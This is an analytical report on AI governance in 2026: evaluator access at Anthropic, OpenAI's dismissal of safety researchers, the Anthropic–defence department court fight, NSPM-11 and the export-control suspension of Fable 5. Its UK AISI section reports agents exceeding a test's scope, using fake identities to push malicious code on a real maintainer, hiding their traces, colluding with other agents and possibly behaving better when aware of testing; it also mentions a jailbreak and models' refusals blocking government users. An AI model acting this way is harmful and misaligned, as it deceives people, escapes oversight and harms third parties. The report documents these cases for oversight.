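METR was given much more access at Anthropic than its one-off API tests had allowed. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that the six team members had company hardware, a workspace and almost the same internal permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the same report, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

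Anthropic uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators therefore read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as they can. The public has to trust their judgement on the rest.

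Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that expected harm from known misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the private version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

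The private version contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback.

Anthropic redacted far more in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for the work. The study took about 27 person-weeks, so completing it within the American scheme's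 30-day limit would require six or seven people.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

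The evidence that METR could publish supports a wide range of estimates of how much progress has sped up. Using Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An outsider could therefore accept every published number and still doubt that the pace of progress had doubled. METR also saw unpublished evidence, but much of it was open to several interpretations too, so full publication might have improved the debate without settling it.

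*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its progress considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the company's uncertainty.

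METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, but Anthropic's stated reason doesn't mention it.

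| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment | The private risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November review of automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Any removals that mattered to the conclusions are described |
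| November assessment of research speed | Eleven weeks of work at the company | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In the November assessment, it also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Redaction had mattered less in the spring, when METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reported that, apart from cases it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

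Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that an auditor normally checks a standard claim by an accepted method, but AI companies don't yet make such claims about loss of control. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught a model to do well on the tests. Researchers therefore need to argue about the evidence itself, which they can't do if only one evaluator has seen it.

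Cotra's argument is most persuasive when experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they did in November. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is also reasonable, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research could accelerate the race. Several independent evaluators could read the same private evidence and publish separate judgements. This wouldn't replace public debate, but it would show whether a conclusion depended on one team's views. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, but it hasn't announced that all three will review the same material.

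### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on what its staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

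The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers handled, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and what the investigation found. The two accounts may both be partly true, because an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share information that the permission doesn't cover, and an employer is entitled to enforce that limit.

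Whoever is right, an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who isn't sure what they may disclose, will probably tell an evaluator less. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews, and an evaluator can't easily tell when an interviewee has left something out. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what staff may disclose, and by naming someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day. They could also promise not to punish honest mistakes made within those terms.

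### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

Security rules for evaluators mostly assume that a person will steal or leak something, but in July 2026 the model itself caused a problem during a UK AISI evaluation. AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. As a trusted tester, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

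AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used this access to try to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

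The evaluation comprised 122 runs with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in such tests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task was impossible within its limits. Other agents, however, had everything they needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond its scope.

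The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It published its account on 4 August and planned an independent review by METR.

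Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a further report from the institute followed in October. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A warning in the prompt is therefore a weak safeguard. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

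Private evaluators have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, who had told the models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including the fourth case, only when it was preparing material for outside review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

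Ordinary thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the theft would have been far more dangerous if the key had given access to a helpful-only model.

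UK AISI has since required its teams to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Restricting internet access could make some tests less realistic, since human attackers have it, so the institute is building finer network controls that would let an agent download the tools it needs but not contact strangers.

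## How defence users gained, lost and contested access

Defence agencies want frontier models for their own work as well as for testing. The best public record of how they get these models comes from a legal dispute. In February 2026 the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The court papers describe how Claude reached classified networks, what Anthropic could see there, and how the department tried to remove Claude. They cover only one supplier, and each side was arguing its case, so they are most reliable on points that neither side disputed.

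### The route onto a classified network

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a March court decision. In March 2025 the defence department started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work. Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", which standard Claude models may refuse to handle.

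The government vetted the hosting, the company and each new model separately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not secret). Claude Gov ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also needed a Top Secret clearance, which the department's counterintelligence agency granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance stays with the company when it releases new models. Repeating the 18-month process for every model would be unworkable, since Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by about two months.

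Each new model must still pass tests. Anthropic gives the model to the department or its main contractor, and then cloud companies and the department check its security and performance. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with human responses and a baseline for the model. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. As the court describes it, this is black-box testing, which is poor at finding a hidden trigger.

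Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those two prohibitions in place, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

### What the developer can no longer see

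Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company can influence how its models operate for the department "only prior to operational deployment". Anthropic stores the traffic from its public models, filters requests and can close accounts, but it can do none of this with Claude Gov. It can't read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic has no access to the scores. An update requires a new model, which the department tests before replacing the old one.

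The supplier therefore can't check whether the customer follows the usage policy. If an analyst used Claude Gov to build files on thousands of Americans, the model might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic would learn of the attempt only if someone told the company. Engineers who work inside an agency, as Anthropic's reportedly did at the NSA, may see more, though secrecy rules would limit what they could report. If a customer broke the policy, Anthropic's main remaining option would be to withhold the next model.

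Isolation also makes ordinary faults harder to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that a commercial Claude model was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. On a classified network, Anthropic would depend on users to describe the refusal, and those users might not be allowed to share the prompt that caused it.

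### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left the negotiators little room for an exception.

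Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

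Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation came on 3 March, while talks continued. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received its designation letter later that day. On 5 March the chief information officer gave the department's units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

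Civilian agencies moved faster, although the dispute was about defence systems. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One company with a contract at the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

### Two courts, two answers

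Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, lets the department exclude a company from its contracts and subcontracts. Both deal with risks such as sabotage and apply only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

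Section 4713 normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent cases. Anthropic argues there was no emergency, because the department had known about the restrictions for more than a year and planned to use Claude for another six months. It also argues that Congress wrote the law with foreign suppliers such as Kaspersky and Huawei in mind. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier designation under the section.

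The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March that the two laws have separate routes to court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| Court | Actions under review | First ruling, 2026 | Main ruling, 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, Northern California | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, section 3252 designation | 26 March: blocked all three | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | In August, observers expected the government to appeal |
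| Federal appeals court, District of Columbia | Section 4713 designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 | Request for a rehearing by the full court pending on 20 November |

Anthropic's wins in California lifted the orders that had led civilian agencies to drop Claude and that barred military contractors from unrelated business with the company. The wins did not restore Anthropic's place in defence contracts, because the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

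In California, the department had abandoned much of its original case by the time of the August ruling. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, which might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism and ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. It also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first.

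The appeals court had shown more deference from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. In their view, the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

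The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

Both rulings could be right about the statutes, which differ in wording and procedure. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from largely the same events. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

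Until the courts settle the question, other suppliers can't be sure what they risk by refusing a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable. A supplier might respond by accepting every term or by avoiding defence work altogether.

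### Who should set the limits

The department argued from democratic control, saying that voters choose the president and military commanders answer to him, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. It also considered the two restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The appeals court agreed that the president and the secretary should balance the risks.

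Michael also raised a practical worry, saying in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any power beyond the usage policy, and noted that Michael was describing an offer to relax a restriction. But even under that offer, a commander who needed an exception within minutes would have had to wait for the company's permission.

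Amodei told the department that Anthropic based the restrictions on its understanding of how Claude fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows uses of Americans' data that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

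The restriction on selecting targets without a human is largely a technical matter, because the department could test whether Claude is reliable enough, using Anthropic's failure data. Anthropic has a good case for withholding approval until those tests exist. Domestic surveillance is mainly a political question, and Congress is better placed than a supplier or a defence secretary to decide how far the government may go in watching its own citizens. But if the law is out of date, a promise to obey it gives less protection than the department suggested, and a contract clause may be a useful stopgap.

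Neither side's position required a designation. The department could have ended the contract and bought another model, as Anthropic acknowledged. Ordinary procurement law would have let the department do this without deciding whether Anthropic was a potential saboteur.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on the department's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The Center argues that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's demands on lawful use.

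The agreement between OpenAI and the department reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei had just lost the customer that OpenAI gained, so his dismissal is weak evidence about how the safeguards worked. Judging by the memo, the two companies seem to have disagreed about where to place limits. Technical controls may be easier to enforce than a usage policy, but only if they keep working on a network the developer can't see.

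The timing makes it hard to draw a lesson about adoption. OpenAI's contract shows that the department could find another supplier within about a day, but not that dropping the restrictions made military staff trust a model more or that the replacement was as good for their work.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Three months later, on 5 June, Trump turned the administration's side of the argument into policy by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide and prompt access to the strongest frontier models. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. Small Wars Journal's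 *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

Speed is only part of it, however. Agencies must also ensure that the AI they adopt has four properties, which the memorandum defines:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones |
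| Steerability | Users can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives |
| Controllability | Users can monitor its operation and results and correct them |

These definitions set a high standard. No current language model works "without failure" on open-ended tasks, so the requirement means little until an agency specifies the conditions and an acceptable error rate. Steerability could require deeper access than a chat window offers, since shaping a model's internal behaviour may involve fine-tuning. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but it doesn't cover what happens if a model is available before anyone has tested it properly. Pre-release testing by the NSA would help only if the results covered reliability as well as hacking ability.

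The clause on suppliers addresses the central issue in the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies would find it hard to meet this rule with a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer could switch it off. The rule therefore favours separate installations, where the developer also cannot see how the military uses the model. It is less clear whether a refusal learned in training counts as preventing use. If it does, agencies may demand versions close to helpful-only models for everyday work, including by staff who don't need them.

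Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law permits. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, such as for testing or urgent operations, and must report them to two White House advisers. The waivers could let the government exclude a company as a general supplier but still use its best model for a particular task. The defence department reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in the same week (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

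On surveillance, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activity and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses these assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The wording does leave unanswered Anthropic's main objection, which concerned surveillance that the law might allow.

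### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and it showed how little a supplier may know. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

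Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reported Amodei saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Amodei has an interest in giving this answer, but it is consistent with the undisputed evidence in the California case that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts.

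Even full access to the prompts might not have settled the matter. If Claude had summarised an intelligence report that still described the school as a military building, its summary could have been accurate and still have contributed to the deaths. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need the original intelligence, Palantir's logs, Claude's output and an account of what the officers did with it. Only the military is likely to be able to assemble all four.

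Anthropic's two prohibitions would probably not have applied either. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. A strike that a human approves is not autonomous in the usual sense, even if that person relies heavily on the software. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. An overseer would need to know that time, because a rule requiring a human decision does little if the human has no time to question the recommendation.

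### What the cases show about trust and adoption

Official figures show little about how widely defence staff use these tools. The California ruling discusses GenAI.mil without giving a number of users, and NSPM-11 neither sets a target for use nor requires agencies to publish one. The clearest official number is the $200 million in Anthropic's agreement, but this was a two-year spending ceiling, and the department cancelled the agreement early. The count of Maven's targets measures the pace of a campaign and doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of other software and people.

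The cases show that a supplier's restrictions need not prevent adoption. The department used Claude for more than a year under the two prohibitions, expanded its use and, according to Anthropic, gave only positive feedback on its performance. The government didn't dispute this. Perhaps the restrictions caused no trouble because nobody had yet wanted to do what they forbade.

Parts of the government also still wanted the company's models despite this distrust. By mid-April, about six weeks after the designation, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview. Its officials may have trusted the supplier more than Hegseth did, or they may have decided that the model was worth the risk. An agency's use of a model is a poor measure of its trust in the supplier when that model is much better than the alternatives.

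Falling use would be just as hard to interpret. Customers who dropped Claude in March did so because of a government order or fear of one, so their leaving is weak evidence of how much they trusted the model. The public cases are also unusual because they ended in court or in a disaster. A defence office that quietly used a model for two years, or quietly dropped it because it made too many mistakes, would leave no public record.

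The department could learn more from its own data by comparing units that had to replace Claude with units that had always used another model. It could measure how the speed and accuracy of each group's work changed over the same months. The war would complicate this difference-in-differences comparison if it placed heavier demands on one group, but choosing units with similar duties would reduce the problem. The department could publish the size of the change without revealing the work.

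## What happened when access was suddenly withdrawn

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the two, which are versions of one model, three days earlier. It switched both off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Fable 5's users had to carry on with other models, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effects of losing a frontier model.

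### The order of 12 June

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends such a letter to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has often sent these letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

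Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. A 2018 statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that worry. But the regulation is tied to specific countries, while the letter also required licences for civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

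The bar applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco therefore counts as sending it to India.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address shows a user's rough location, not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only safe course was to shut out Americans too. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked users for passports. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need controls of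 that kind.

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 point out flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Press reports described a bypass that opened up the model's full hacking abilities, including the discovery of unknown flaws, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known.

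Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result holds, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

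### Whether using a model is an export

People who use Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department doesn't already have it.

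The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories do this to Claude. If enough answers can convey a model's abilities, the Commerce Department could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is weaker if distillation, unlike reverse engineering, takes little effort and works well.

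The government's position was strongest when applied to Anthropic's own staff. An employee who works directly with the parameters handles the technology itself, and the Harvard essay accepts that this is probably a release.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

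### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

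On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both versions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

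Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside its evaluators, computing power for its research, and threat reports before publication. It presented much of this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but it was making these promises to a department that could switch its products off again. Loesel had predicted in May that officials with such power could extract concessions, and these promises look like an example.

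Fable 5 came back with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, the older model.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. A published scale would help outsiders judge whether officials had overreacted.

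### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. The request came while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

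OpenAI launched the preview to about 20 companies the next day. It called the step voluntary and said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. If officials could remove a company from the list, they were helping to decide which businesses got a new product first. The list was not public, and according to the law firm Steptoe, there was no way to apply.

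OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The company did not want such a process to become the default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did not reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

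On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. Most customers had waited less than two weeks for a model they had never used, a milder loss than Anthropic's customers suffered.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let foreigners use Fable 5. Critics make the broader claim that no American company can now launch a top model without official approval, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

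Cato complained that nobody outside government knew the conditions for approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that even the administration doesn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

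Another worry is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect because the criteria are unpublished and the list is secret.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the June letter, predicted that a "voluntary" scheme could let officials and a few large companies restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. It also suggested that the large companies might welcome this because it would keep out rivals. The GPT-5.6 preview partly fits the prediction, since it had a small circle of partners and no criteria, but it ended within a fortnight. OpenAI's objections also suggest that it didn't welcome the arrangement, though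 it may have liked the principle and been annoyed by the delay.

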